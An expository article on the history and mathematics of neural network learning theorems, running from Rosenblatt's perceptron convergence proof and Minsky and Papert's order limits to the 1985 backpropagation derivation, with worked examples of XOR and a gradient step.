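# Is there a learning theorem for multilayer neural networks? What the backpropagation papers of the 1980s showed and what has been proved since

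## The perceptron theorem and what a multilayer version would have to say

An artificial neural network consists of simple computing units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds the products and passes on a value that depends on the total. Training a network means changing its weights until its outputs are correct. A learning theorem is a proof that a given training rule reaches such weights under stated conditions.

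The best-known learning theorem concerns the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958 and which has a single layer of adjustable weights between its inputs and its output. If any weights solve the task, Rosenblatt's training rule finds some that do. Most networks now in use have many layers. In 1969 the computer scientists Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert doubted that anyone would find a comparable theorem for such networks. In 1985 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams described a way to train them and said that it answered the challenge, while conceding that they could not guarantee it would find a solution whenever one exists. Mathematicians have proved a good deal since, but how much of it amounts to a learning theorem depends on what such a theorem would have to contain.

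### One unit and its training rule

A perceptron unit takes d input numbers, multiplies each by its weight and adds up the results. If the total exceeds a threshold, the unit outputs +1. Otherwise it outputs −1. The threshold is also adjustable. To keep the formulas simple, it is standard to replace it with the weight on an extra input that is always 1. The output is then the sign of w·x, the sum of weights times inputs. In a note published in Rosenblatt's *Collected Technical Papers, Volume 2* (1963), Carl Kesler and George Nagy proved that this can be done without loss of generality, and that the set of solvable problems is the same whether "off" is written as 0 or as −1.

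Each of the n training examples is an input x with a label y, the correct answer, which is +1 or −1. The unit classifies an example correctly when w·x has the same sign as y, that is, when y(w·x) is positive. A w·x of zero counts as a mistake.

The perceptron rule goes through the examples one at a time. If the unit is right, the weights w stay as they are. If it is wrong, the rule adds the input x to the weights when the answer should have been +1 and subtracts it when the answer should have been −1, so w becomes w + yx, where y is the correct answer. This raises y(w·x) by the squared length of x, so the unit does better on that example. But it may now do worse on others, and if each correction causes another mistake, the corrections might never stop. A theorem is needed to show when they must stop.

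### The theorem and its proof

Let R be the length of the longest input. Suppose some weight vector u of length 1 classifies every example correctly with a margin of at least γ > 0, meaning that y(u·x) ≥ γ for every example. Examples for which such a u exists are called linearly separable. The perceptron convergence theorem states that the rule, starting from zero weights, then makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes, regardless of the order of the examples or how often they repeat.

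The proof needs only two quantities, the overlap w·u between the current weights and the solution, and the squared length of w.

Each mistake adds y(u·x) to the overlap, and that is at least γ. After k mistakes, then, w·u is at least kγ.

Each mistake also changes the squared length of w, from |w|² to |w|² + 2y(w·x) + |x|². The middle term cannot be positive, because the rule changes w only when the unit is wrong. So the squared length grows by at most R² each time, and after k mistakes |w| is at most R√k.

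But u has length 1, so the overlap w·u can never be larger than |w|. Put the two bounds together:

kγ ≤ w·u ≤ |w| ≤ R√k, and therefore k ≤ (R/γ)².

The overlap grows in proportion to the number of mistakes, but the length grows only in proportion to the square root of that number, so the mistakes must eventually stop.

Novikoff (1963), in *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*, gave essentially this argument, which he had first presented in a talk in April 1962. By then the result was already among the most often re-proved in the field, and some early proofs were so unclear that "reasonable men" had doubted it. Novikoff let the weights start anywhere and showed that the corrections stop after a finite number of steps if satisfactory weights exist. Later treatments, such as Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2013), *Perceptron Mistake Bounds*, give an explicit bound on the number of corrections. The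 theorem is usually credited jointly to Rosenblatt, H. D. Block and Novikoff, as in *Efficiency versus Convergence of Boolean Kernels for On-Line Learning Algorithms* (2011).

Neither n nor d appears in the bound. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that running the rule repeatedly over a fixed set of examples eventually produces weights that separate the set. Every unsuccessful pass contains at least one mistake, so the mistake bound also limits the number of passes. *Learning Depth-3 Circuits with Polynomial Savings* (2026) uses the theorem as a lemma in an argument that depends on the bound not growing with d, the number of weights.

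### OR, which the rule solves, and XOR, which it cannot

The logical function OR is true if at least one of its two inputs is true. If we write true as +1 and false as −1 and add the constant input, the four examples are (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1) with label +1, and (−1, −1, 1) with label −1. Every input has squared length 3, so R² = 3.

The weights (1, 1, 1) give the totals 3, 1, 1 and −1, all with the correct sign. Dividing these weights by √3 makes their length 1 and the smallest total 1/√3 in absolute value. That is the margin γ, and no other choice of u gives a larger one. The bound is (R/γ)² = 3 × 3 = 9 mistakes.

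In the following run, the rule makes three mistakes, against a worst case of nine. The weights start at zero, and the first example is (−1, −1, 1). The total is 0, which counts as a mistake, and the weights become (1, 1, −1). The next example, (−1, 1, 1), gives −1 where the label is +1, so the weights become (0, 2, 0). The example (1, −1, 1) then gives −2, a third mistake, and the weights become (1, 1, 1), which classify every example correctly.

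The coding affects the speed of learning but not which problems are solvable. With 0 in place of −1, the best margin for OR shrinks to 1/3 and the bound rises to 27. Kesler and Nagy saw a similar effect in simulations of a five-input unit. Training with −1 and +1 took 0.58 times as many passes as training with 0 and 1 when four of the five inputs were active in each pattern, and 1.2 times as many when only one was active.

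XOR, "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of the two inputs is true. Its labels are the same as OR's except that (1, 1) has label −1. Suppose a single unit with weights w₁ and w₂, and weight b on the constant input, got all four cases right. Then w₁ − w₂ + b and −w₁ + w₂ + b would both be positive, and adding them shows that b is positive. But w₁ + w₂ + b and −w₁ − w₂ + b would both be negative, and adding them shows that b is negative. So no such weights exist, and the best a single unit can do is three cases out of four.

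XOR doesn't satisfy the theorem's condition, so the theorem doesn't apply. If the rule starts from zero weights and sees (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) in that order, it makes a mistake on all four. The four corrections cancel, so the weights return to (0, 0, 0) and the next pass repeats the same mistakes. Mohri and Rostamizadeh give a mistake bound for data that no unit can separate, but it includes the total amount by which the best available weights fall short, summed over all the mistakes so far. On XOR that total grows by at least 4 with every pass, so the bound doesn't imply that the rule ever stops making mistakes.

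### What changes with a hidden layer

Two more units are enough to compute XOR. The first unit computes OR, as above. The second computes AND, with weights of 1 on both inputs and −1 on the constant input. The third takes the outputs of the first two as its inputs and fires when OR is true and AND is false, using weights of 1 on OR, −1 on AND and −1 on the constant input.

The units in the middle are hidden units, which lie between input and output and whose correct values are not given in the training data. For the input (1, −1), the data give the label +1 for the final output, but not the correct value for the unit that came to compute AND, or any indication that a unit should compute AND at all. The perceptron rule cannot train such a unit, because the rule adds yx and the data give no y for it. Hinton (1989), surveying the learning procedures of the time, wrote that the simple ones can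 only form associations between representations specified from outside.

The perceptron theorem still applies to a multilayer network if the hidden units are fixed in advance, their outputs are treated as ordinary inputs, and only the output unit is trained. Liu (2023), in *Reading Perceptrons*, a guide to the mathematics of Minsky and Papert's book, points out that the book's chapter on learning deals with exactly this case. Training then succeeds only if the chosen hidden units make the task separable.

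Hidden units cause another problem besides their missing labels. The proof above worked because each correction increases the weights' overlap with a fixed solution u. The same inequality holds for every solution, so each correction moves the weights towards all of them at once. The solutions also form one connected region, because the point halfway between any two weight vectors that separate the examples separates them too. This can fail in a network with hidden units. Swapping the two hidden units of the XOR network, along with their connections to the output, gives a different setting of the weights that computes the same function. If we average the two settings weight by weight, both hidden units end up with weights 1, 1 and 0, and the output unit ends up with 0, 0 and −1. The averaged network answers −1 to everything, so it gets half the cases wrong. A rule that moves towards one solution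 may be moving away from another, and there is no obvious replacement for u in the perceptron proof.

### Error surfaces and gradient descent

Multilayer networks therefore need a different kind of training rule. Most small changes to a threshold unit's weights leave its output the same, and the rest flip it, so small changes usually don't show which way to adjust the weights. The usual rule begins by replacing threshold units with smooth ones, whose output rises gradually from one value to another as their total increases, so that small changes do show this. Training then tries to reduce the error, or loss, which is a number such as the squared difference between output and target, summed over the examples. The error surface is the error plotted as a height over the space of all possible weight settings.

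Gradient descent repeatedly changes all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error fastest. The gradient is the list of the error's slopes, one for each weight, and a step replaces w by w − η × gradient, where η is the learning rate. In a multilayer network, backpropagation, or error propagation, is the backward pass that computes these slopes. With a single weight and error (w − 3)², the slope is 2(w − 3). With η = 0.1, each step cuts the distance to 3 by a fifth, so a weight that starts at 0 moves to 0.6, then 1.08, and so on towards 3. With η above 1, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the weight moves further and further from 3.

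This example is safe, given a sensible η, because its error surface is convex, like a bowl. Convex means that the error midway between any two weight settings is no higher than the average of the errors at those two settings. On a convex surface, a flat spot can only be at the bottom.

The squared error of a linear network without hidden units, whose output is w·x with no threshold, is always convex. Along any straight line through the space of weights, each output changes at a constant rate, so each example's squared error is a parabola opening upwards, or a constant if the output doesn't change. The sum of these is also an upward parabola or a constant. The error surface may have a flat trough along its bottom, but every local minimum is a global minimum.

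For OR, the lowest error is at the weights (½, ½, ½). The outputs there are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, which all have the right sign, and the total squared error is 1. For XOR, the lowest error is 4, at (0, 0, 0), where the output is 0 for every input. Gradient descent will always find these weights, but they don't separate the two classes.

With a hidden unit, the error surface is no longer convex, even if every unit is linear. The smallest case has one input x, one hidden unit and one output, with weights a and b, so the output is abx. For a single example with input 1 and target 1, the error is (1 − ab)². This is zero at a = b = 1 and at a = b = −1, but it is 1 at the midpoint between them, a = b = 0. If the surface were convex, the error at the midpoint could be no greater than the average of the errors at the two ends, which is zero.

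The slope is zero in both directions at a = b = 0. A point where the gradient is zero is called a stationary point, and there are several kinds.

- A minimum is a point from which no small move lowers the error, like w = 0 on the surface w².
- A maximum is a point from which no small move raises it, like w = 0 on 1 − w².
- A saddle point is one from which the error falls in some directions and rises in others. The point a = b = 0 above is a saddle: move a and b up together and the error drops below 1, but move one up and the other down and it climbs.

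Gradient descent can get stuck at a saddle point. If the little network starts with a exactly equal to −b, small steps shrink both weights towards zero and training stalls with an error of 1. If a differs even slightly from −b, training gets past the saddle point.

A global minimum is a setting of the weights with the lowest error the network can reach. A bad local minimum is a setting with higher error that no small change improves. For example, suppose the error for a single weight w is 3w⁴ − 16w³ + 18w² + 27. Its slope is 12w(w − 1)(w − 3), so it has stationary points at 0, 1 and 3, where the error is 27, 32 and 0. The point at 3 is the global minimum and the point at 0 is a bad local minimum. Small downhill steps end at 0 if training starts below 1 and at 3 if it starts above 1, so the result depends on the initialization, the weights training starts from.

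### Six things a theorem might claim

A learning theorem for multilayer networks could claim any of the following, or several at once.

1. Good weights exist: some setting of the network's weights solves the task.
2. The training method computes the gradient of the error correctly.
3. Gradient descent settles at a stationary point.
4. That point is a global minimum.
5. Descent reaches it in feasible time.
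6. The trained network is right on new inputs.

These claims are separate. A linear unit on XOR satisfies claims 2 to 5 but fails claim 1. The network with error (1 − ab)² satisfies claims 1 to 3 but fails claim 4 if it starts from an unlucky point.

The perceptron theorem assumes claim 1, that good weights exist. This is the condition of separability, and someone has to check it for each task. Claim 2 hardly arises, because the correction yx comes straight from the example and nothing has to be computed through other layers. The theorem proves claims 3 and 4 together in a strong form, because the corrections stop altogether, and if every example keeps coming round, they can stop only when all the examples are classified correctly.

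Claim 5 was disputed early on. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert called it vacuous to cite the convergence theorem as assurance that a machine will eventually learn. A physical perceptron can store only finitely many weight settings, so a machine that simply tried them all would also eventually find the right one. The rule should be judged by its speed relative to that search. They reported tasks, some of them of geometric interest, where the convergence time grows faster than exponentially with the size of the input. The bound (R/γ)² partly answers this objection, because it guarantees fast convergence when the margin is large, but it becomes enormous when the margin is tiny. The perceptron theorem therefore gives claim 5 for some separable tasks and not for others, depending on the margin.

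The theorem covers only the examples that the rule has seen, so it does not include claim 6. The claim does follow if the training examples and the new inputs are also assumed to be independent draws from the same source. Mohri and Rostamizadeh show this using an earlier result by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues. They specify a method for picking one of the weight settings that the rule passed through. With probability 1 − δ, the error rate of that setting on new inputs is at most the number of mistakes divided by n, plus 6√(ln(2(n+1)/δ)/n). With nine mistakes and a million examples, this bound is about 2.5% at 95% confidence. With ten thousand examples it is about 22%, so the guarantee is loose.

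### Claim 1: networks that can compute almost anything

Claim 1 was the first to be settled in general for multilayer networks. *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (Cybenko, 1989) covers networks with one hidden layer of m units and a plain weighted sum at the output. The hidden units can use any continuous function σ that goes to 0 for very negative totals and to 1 for very positive ones. For any continuous function f on inputs between 0 and 1, and any tolerance ε > 0, there are a number m and a set of weights for which the network's output differs from f by less than ε at every input. This property is called universal approximation.

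The proof is by contradiction. Suppose such networks cannot approximate every continuous function. Standard theorems of functional analysis then imply that positive and negative mass, not zero everywhere, can be spread over the input space so that the output of every possible hidden unit, weighted by this mass, averages to zero. As a unit's weights grow, its smooth S-curve sharpens into a step, so the net mass on either side of every flat cut through the input space must also be zero. Cybenko shows that this can happen only if the mass is zero everywhere, which is a contradiction.

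Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, reached a similar result by another route and allowed hard thresholds too. They also proved something closer to a training problem: for any n distinct inputs with any targets, a network with n hidden units can produce every target exactly. The construction uses a direction along which the n inputs all lie at different positions, and gives each input a threshold unit that switches on just before it. Each output weight is then the jump from one target to the next. Later work showed that one hidden layer with a continuous σ is universal if and only if σ is not a polynomial, as Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026) state in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*. A polynomial fails because a sum of polynomials of degree 5, for example, never has a degree above 5, however many units there are.

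None of these results is about learning. Cybenko's theorem includes no training rule, starting point or error surface, and its proof shows by contradiction that suitable weights exist, without constructing them. Cybenko wrote that "we have focused only on existence", and suspected "quite strongly" that the great majority of problems would need astronomical numbers of units. The exact fit with n units does come with a recipe, but it sets each weight by hand from a list of the answers, which gives no reason to think that gradient descent would find those weights or any others that work. The resulting network is a staircase through the training examples and isn't guaranteed to be right between them.

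The vocabulary of the time made this easy to miss. In the abstract of his 1991 paper on approximation, Hornik writes that under mild conditions continuous mappings "can be learned" by such networks, but his results support only "approximated". Hornik and colleagues were more careful in their 1989 paper, which concluded that when a network fails in an application, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or targets that the inputs do not determine.

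## What Minsky and Papert proved in 1969, and what they conjectured

*Perceptrons* (1969) contains theorems about what one kind of machine can represent and a conjecture about machines with more layers. The machine in the theorems already has hidden units, but learning does not change them.

### The machine and the idea of order

The input is a grid of points that Minsky and Papert called the retina, R. Each point is on (1) or off (0), and a figure is the set of points that are on. The number of points, |R|, is the input size d. Between the retina and the output is a layer of partial predicates. Each is a yes-or-no test on some of the points, such as "points 3 and 7 are both on", and outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no. A single threshold unit takes these values as inputs and answers yes or no. The builder fixes the partial predicates in advance and training changes only the output unit, so the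 perceptron theorem applies.

Rosenblatt's Mark 1 machine had this shape. Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) describes it as having 400 input points, 512 middle units and 8 output units, with each middle unit connected to at most 40 of the input points.

A theory of such machines needs some limit on the partial predicates, because otherwise a single predicate could compute the whole task and the output unit would only have to pass on the result. Minsky and Papert mainly limited how many points a predicate may depend on. The order of a task is the smallest k for which the machine can do the task with partial predicates that each depend on at most k points, with no limit on the number of predicates or the size of the weights.

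OR has order 1, since a threshold unit can add up the inputs. XOR has order 2. The machine can answer yes when x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ is above zero, and the product x₁x₂ is a predicate that depends on both points. Some tasks that seem to involve the whole figure also have a low order. Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, showed that a machine of order 3 can tell whether a figure is convex, however large the retina. For every pair of points, it checks whether both are on while their midpoint is off, and it answers yes if this never happens.

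### Parity

Parity is the task of deciding whether an odd number of points are on. With two points it is XOR. Minsky and Papert proved that parity has order |R|, which means that at least one partial predicate must depend on every point in the retina.

Suppose a machine of order k computes parity. We can rewrite each of its partial predicates as a weighted sum of products of at most k inputs. For example, "x₁ or x₂" is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. Minsky and Papert called such a product a mask, and it equals 1 only if all its points are on. So we can assume that every partial predicate is a mask.

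Parity depends only on how many points are on, so the machine still computes parity if we shuffle the points. Its total is above the threshold for odd figures and at or below it for even ones, and that stays true when we average the total over all shuffles. After averaging, all masks of the same size have the same weight.

A figure with t points on satisfies t masks of one point, t(t − 1)/2 masks of two points and, in general, as many masks of j points as there are ways to choose j things from t. That number is a polynomial in t of degree j, so the averaged total minus the threshold is a polynomial in t of degree at most k. It must be positive when t is odd and zero or negative when t is even. Raising the threshold slightly makes the even values strictly negative. The polynomial then changes sign d times between t = 0 and t = d, so it has at least d roots. A polynomial of degree k has at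 most k roots, so k is at least d. For XOR, order 1 would require a straight line that is at or below zero at t = 0, above zero at t = 1 and at or below zero again at t = 2.

The machine also needs many predicates and large weights. Minsky and Papert showed that if all the partial predicates are masks, it needs every possible mask, about 2^d of them. The weights can be 1 for masks of one point, −2 for two points, 4 for three and so on. Liu shows that with whole-number weights, the mask covering all d points needs a weight of at least 2^(d−1) in absolute value, which is 524,288 for 20 inputs. The perceptron rule changes a weight by 1 at each correction, and it changes this one only when every point is on, so the machine would have to get that one figure wrong at least 524,288 times. Minsky and Papert saw this as having a "practically fatal effect" on such learning machines.

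### Connectedness

A figure is connected if we can get from any of its squares to any other by moving only between squares of the figure that share an edge. Minsky and Papert proved that no fixed order is enough to recognise connectedness on every retina. The required order grows at least in proportion to the cube root of d, and they improved this lower bound to the square root of d while the 1967 paper was in press.

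The proof of the cube-root bound uses a grid of 2r + 1 rows, each 4r² squares wide. Rows 1, 3, 5 and so on are completely filled, and the r rows between them can vary. The figure is connected exactly when each of those r rows has at least one filled square, joining the full rows above and below. A machine that recognises connectedness can therefore also check that none of r boxes of 4r² squares is empty.

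Shuffling the squares within a box doesn't affect the answer, so the averaging argument used for parity gives a polynomial of degree at most k in the r counts of filled squares. If box i has (t − (2i − 1))² filled squares, then as t runs from 0 to 2r, exactly one box is empty at every odd t and none is empty at every even t. Substituting these counts gives a polynomial in t of degree at most 2k that changes sign 2r times, so k is at least r. The grid has about 8r³ squares, so r is about half the cube root of d.

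A shorter argument covers machines whose predicates each depend on only a small disc of the retina. It uses a long disconnected figure that becomes connected if either its left end or its right end is altered, but is disconnected if both are. Each alteration alone must raise the total above the threshold. No predicate depends on both ends, so altering both raises the total by the sum of the two increases, and the machine wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

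Connectedness is typical of tasks that depend only on a figure's topology. Liu explains that any such task whose order stays bounded as the retina grows depends only on the Euler number, which is the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes. For comparison, Minsky and Papert gave short programs for parity and connectedness that look at one point after another. The parity program remembers a single bit, and the connectedness program keeps track of two positions.

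These theorems hold for every choice of output weights. They show that claim 1, the existence of good weights, fails for machines whose predicates each depend on only part of the input. They don't show whether a rule could train hidden units, because these machines have no trainable ones.

### Hidden units that see the whole input

The limits on order don't apply if each hidden unit can take input from every point. This is the case in a Gamba perceptron, which Minsky and Papert named after the builder of several such machines. Each of its partial predicates may depend on all the points but must itself be a threshold unit. A Gamba perceptron is therefore a network with one hidden layer, like the three-unit network that computes XOR.

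A Gamba perceptron computes the parity of d inputs with only d hidden units. The first fires if at least one point is on, the second if at least two are, and so on. The output unit adds their outputs with alternating weights of +1 and −1. If five points are on, five units fire and the total is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. If four are on, the total is 0. For 20 inputs, this takes 20 hidden units instead of about a million masks.

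In 1967 Minsky and Papert wrote of machines built from several perceptrons that "unfortunately we do not understand them very well." Order can't be used to prove limits on these machines when every unit can see every point, and Minsky and Papert found no way to extend the averaging argument to the weights inside the hidden units. They conjectured, without proof, that a Gamba machine for connectedness would need nearly as many hidden units as there are closed curves that fit on the retina.

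### Attempts to train hidden layers before 1969

Researchers already knew that hidden units could compute XOR, and that training them was the obstacle. Olazaran cites a 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins, which noted that layered networks could compute any logical function but that nobody had found a general way to train the intermediate layers.

Rosenblatt (1962), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, described a "back-propagating error correction procedure". If changes at the output did not quickly correct a mistake, the procedure passed corrections back to the hidden units, choosing partly at random which of them to change. Despite the name, it did not compute a gradient. Rosenblatt gave a theorem that the procedure would reach a solution with probability 1 if one existed and every example kept recurring, but the theorem put no useful limit on how long this would take. The book ends with a list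 of unsolved problems, quoted by Olazaran, that includes finding an efficient way to train the connections before the last layer.

At Stanford University, Bernard Widrow and his students worked on the Madaline, a network of threshold units called Adalines. When the output was wrong, their procedure first looked for the smallest set of changes in the first layer that would correct it, choosing the units that were easiest to change. It changed the second layer only if that failed. Widrow reported in 1962 that this worked well in experiments, including some with three units in the first layer and one in the second. Years later he told Olazaran that the group had succeeded only when the second layer was fixed and known in advance. When both layers could change, he said, "we didn't have any general rule for adapting the first layer".

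A third group, at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), built a machine called Minos. It used a committee, an odd number of trainable threshold units that decide by majority vote. Duda and Nilsson (1965) wrote in *Calculus of Networks of Adaptive Elements*, a proposal to the US Air Force, that the central questions about a single threshold unit had been well answered, but that the theory of networks was incomplete "despite considerable effort". Several training rules had good informal arguments behind them but hardly any proofs, so Duda and Nilsson proposed to compare the rules by simulation. Nilsson wrote in his textbook of the same year that no efficient procedure was known for training the units and their voting strengths together.

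All three groups used threshold units, so they could not train hidden units with the method that worked for a single layer. That method, Widrow's least-mean-squares (LMS) rule, is a form of gradient descent. It measures the error on a unit's weighted sum, before the threshold, where a small change in a weight makes a small change in the error. But a hidden unit's sum affects the output only through its threshold, which gives gradient descent no usable slope.

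Without thresholds in its hidden units, a multilayer network can do no more than a single unit because, as Minsky and Papert pointed out, a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. Gradient descent needed hidden units that were neither linear nor step functions.

### The passage on multilayer machines

Minsky and Papert answered an imagined student who asks whether they have considered perceptrons with many layers on pages 231 and 232 of the 1969 edition. The quotation site Quotewise reproduces most of the passage. They replied that they had found no really interesting class of such perceptrons beyond the Gamba machines. They added that one could build a universal computer out of threshold units, but that this would not turn the theory of perceptrons into a theory of computation.

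Minsky and Papert then gave the student three points to consider. Networks with loops raise all the questions of the general theory of automata. Networks without loops can compute only tasks of finite order if each layer has a limited order. If the only restriction is that there are no loops, "the monster of vacuous generality" returns, because almost anything is possible and there is little to prove.

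The point about limited order holds only if the number of layers is fixed. If each unit takes input from at most k units in the layer below, a unit L layers up can depend on up to k^L inputs. A ten-level tree of two-input XOR networks computes the parity of 1,024 inputs.

Minsky and Papert praised the perceptron for its linearity, its "intriguing learning theorem" and its simplicity as a form of parallel computation. They saw no reason to suppose that these virtues would carry over to many layers, but considered it an important research problem to "elucidate (or reject) our intuitive judgment that the extension ...". They thought someone might discover "some powerful convergence theorem", or "some profound reason for the failure" to produce an interesting learning theorem for multilayer machines.

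The challenge has two parts. A convergence theorem would do for networks with hidden layers what the perceptron theorem does for one unit. A profound reason for failure would be a proof that no rule can do this, or that none can do it in a reasonable time. Both could exist, since a particular rule might provably succeed on particular networks and tasks even if there is no efficient way to train every network on every task. Minsky and Papert did not define "powerful" or "interesting", but they had dismissed guarantees that are no better than trying every setting of the weights, so Rosenblatt's random procedure would hardly have satisfied them.

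Minsky and Papert had no theorem to support their judgement that the extension to multilayer networks was "sterile". O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this judgement "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology", which is fair if "sterile" meant that multilayer networks would be useless. But Minsky and Papert also asked for a theorem, and the success of the networks doesn't provide one.

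### Did the book end the first wave of research?

Olazaran, who interviewed many of the researchers, found that much of the field had collapsed before *Perceptrons* appeared, although a popular account says the book ended neural network research until the 1980s. Widrow's group turned to adaptive antennas around 1965 or 1966, partly out of frustration with multilayer training. SRI's funding for Minos ran out in 1966. SRI's group hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach them the programming language LISP, and began building a robot called Shakey. Minsky told Olazaran that by then "the perceptron project was really dead".

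Rosenblatt was still working on perceptrons when the book appeared, but with little money. The US Office of Naval Research funded only small projects, and the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, had chosen to back symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as symbols and manipulates them by rules. A colleague also blamed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited military funding to research with a direct military use. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

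Minsky and Papert may still bear some responsibility for the field's decline, even though it began before their book appeared. Minsky had argued against perceptrons since the late 1950s, and Olazaran concludes that the arguments were already having an effect by the mid-1960s. In this account, the book gave a final push to a field already in crisis.

Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in a 1970 review that perceptron researchers had treated the simple perceptron as "a temporary handhold", while Minsky and Papert treated it as the final structure. Block also objected to the choice of tasks, since people can't see at a glance whether the number of dots in a newspaper photograph is odd. This is a reasonable defence of the perceptron as a model of human perception, but not as a general-purpose machine. Widrow told Olazaran that the book's definition of a perceptron was so narrow that its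 results were "pretty much irrelevant" to the more complex networks his group was working on.

Minsky and Papert explained their motives in the book's introduction. Perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with such machines, with generally disappointing results. The machines did well on very simple problems but got worse quickly as the problems got harder. Minsky and Papert said they were not against machines that learn, but held that learning anything significant at a reasonable speed requires "some significant prior structure". Papert later retold the popular account as a heavily ironic fairy tale in an essay that appears on the Daily Papert site as *One AI or Many?*. He and Minsky answered their critics at length in the 1988 edition.

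Olazaran goes further and says that nothing in Minsky and Papert's criticism was "necessarily compelling", and that the dispute ended when one side gained more allies and money. This is fair for the step from one trainable layer to many, where they had only their intuition, but too strong for the theorems, which they proved. Bottou (2017), in *Foreword (Perceptrons. Reissue of the 1988 expanded edition)*, calls whether the book killed the research "the wrong question" and would rather know what Minsky and Papert understood that neural network researchers missed in the 1960s, again in the 1980s and probably since.

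## What the papers of 1985 and 1986 derived and what they simulated

The best-known answer to Minsky and Papert's challenge appeared in September 1985 as a technical report from the University of California, San Diego. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) claimed two contributions in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (ICS Report 8506). The theoretical one was an efficient way to compute the gradient of the error in a network with hidden units, and the empirical one was a set of simulations in which "the apparently fatal problem of local minima" hardly ever appeared. The report became a chapter of the 1986 book *Parallel Distributed Processing*, and a short paper in *Nature* followed in October 1986.

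### The rule for one hidden layer

Widrow's LMS rule, which Rumelhart and colleagues called the delta rule, changes each weight in a single layer by the product of the learning rate, the unit's error, and the input on that connection. Their generalized delta rule does the same for every weight in a multilayer network. The difficulty is finding an error for the hidden units, which have no target values.

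Suppose a network has d inputs, m hidden units and one output unit. Let wⱼᵢ be the weight from input i to hidden unit j, and vⱼ the weight from hidden unit j to the output unit. As before, each unit also has a weight on a constant input of 1. Each unit applies a smooth function f to the weighted sum of its inputs. Rumelhart and colleagues mostly used the logistic function, f(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), which rises from 0 to 1 as a increases. Its slope is f(a)(1 − f(a)), so we can compute the slope from the unit's output alone.

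The forward pass computes the hidden outputs and then the final output:

hⱼ = f(aⱼ), where aⱼ is the sum of wⱼᵢxᵢ over all inputs i

o = f(s), where s is the sum of vⱼhⱼ over all hidden units j

If the target is t, the error on this example is E = ½(t − o)². Training requires the slope of E with respect to each weight, which the chain rule gives. When one quantity affects another through several steps, the overall slope is the product of the slopes of the steps.

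Consider an output weight vⱼ. Raising it slightly raises s by hⱼ times as much, which raises o by o(1 − o) times as much again, and E changes at the rate −(t − o) as o rises. The slope of E is the product of these three factors. Only hⱼ differs from one output weight to another, so it helps to give the rest a name:

δ = (t − o) × o(1 − o)

The output unit's error signal, δ, is the rate at which E falls as the unit's total input rises. The slope of E with respect to vⱼ is −δhⱼ.

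The path from a weight wⱼᵢ is longer. Raising it slightly raises aⱼ by xᵢ times as much, then hⱼ by hⱼ(1 − hⱼ) times as much, then s by vⱼ times as much. From there we already know the effect, because E falls at the rate δ as s rises. The hidden unit's error signal is therefore

δⱼ = hⱼ(1 − hⱼ) × vⱼ × δ

and the slope of E for wⱼᵢ is −δⱼxᵢ.

Gradient descent moves each weight against the slope of the error with respect to that weight, so it adds ηδhⱼ to vⱼ and ηδⱼxᵢ to wⱼᵢ. If a hidden unit feeds several units in the next layer, its signal uses the sum of those units' signals, each multiplied by the weight connecting the hidden unit to it. In a deeper network the same calculation repeats one layer at a time from the output back to the input, hence the name error propagation.

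The signal δⱼ measures only whether slightly more or slightly less output from a hidden unit would reduce the error, and how quickly, so it doesn't supply the unit's missing label.

### One pass in numbers

In the XOR example with inputs 1 and 0, where 0 here means "false", the target is 1. The first of the two hidden units has weights 0.3 and −0.1 on the inputs, and the second has −0.2 and 0.4. The output weights are 0.5 and −0.4, and all the constant weights start at zero.

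In the forward pass, the hidden totals are 0.3 and −0.2, so the hidden outputs are 0.574 and 0.450. The output total is 0.5 × 0.574 − 0.4 × 0.450 = 0.107, and the output is 0.527. The error is ½ × 0.473² = 0.112.

In the backward pass, the output unit's signal is δ = 0.473 × 0.527 × 0.473 = 0.118. The first hidden unit's signal is 0.244 × 0.5 × 0.118 = 0.0144, and the second's is 0.248 × (−0.4) × 0.118 = −0.0117. The second is negative because that unit pushes the output down, so lowering its activation would reduce the error.

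With η = 0.5, the output weights become 0.534 and −0.373, and the output unit's constant weight becomes 0.059. The weights from the first input become 0.307 and −0.206, and the hidden units' constant weights become 0.007 and −0.006. The weights from the second input don't change, since that input was 0. If we run the same example again, the output is 0.550 and the error falls to 0.101.

We can check one of the slopes directly by raising the first weight from 0.3 to 0.31 and leaving everything else unchanged. The error falls by 0.000144, which is 0.0144 × 0.01, as expected from the backward pass. The backward pass computes all nine slopes at once, while checking them all this way would take nine extra forward passes.

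### An exact gradient at a low price

The derivation proves that, for smooth units, the backward pass gives the exact gradient. Rumelhart and colleagues also noted that it has the same computational complexity as the forward pass. The forward pass uses one multiplication per weight, and the backward pass uses at most two, one to carry the signal back across the connection and one to compute the slope for that weight. Computing the output and the full gradient therefore takes about three times as many multiplications as computing the output alone, for a network of any size.

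Mathematicians have proved this in a much more general form. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives a 1983 theorem of Walter Baur and Volker Strassen, which shows that the gradient of a polynomial can be computed by a circuit at most five times the size of the smallest circuit for the polynomial. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of Yurii Nesterov's work by Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, proves a version from 1984 that also covers other elementary operations. If a program computes a function in T operations, then the function and its whole gradient can be computed in at most C × T operations, where C depends only on the kinds of operation allowed and not on the number of inputs. This requires extra memory, because the backward pass needs the intermediate values from the forward pass.

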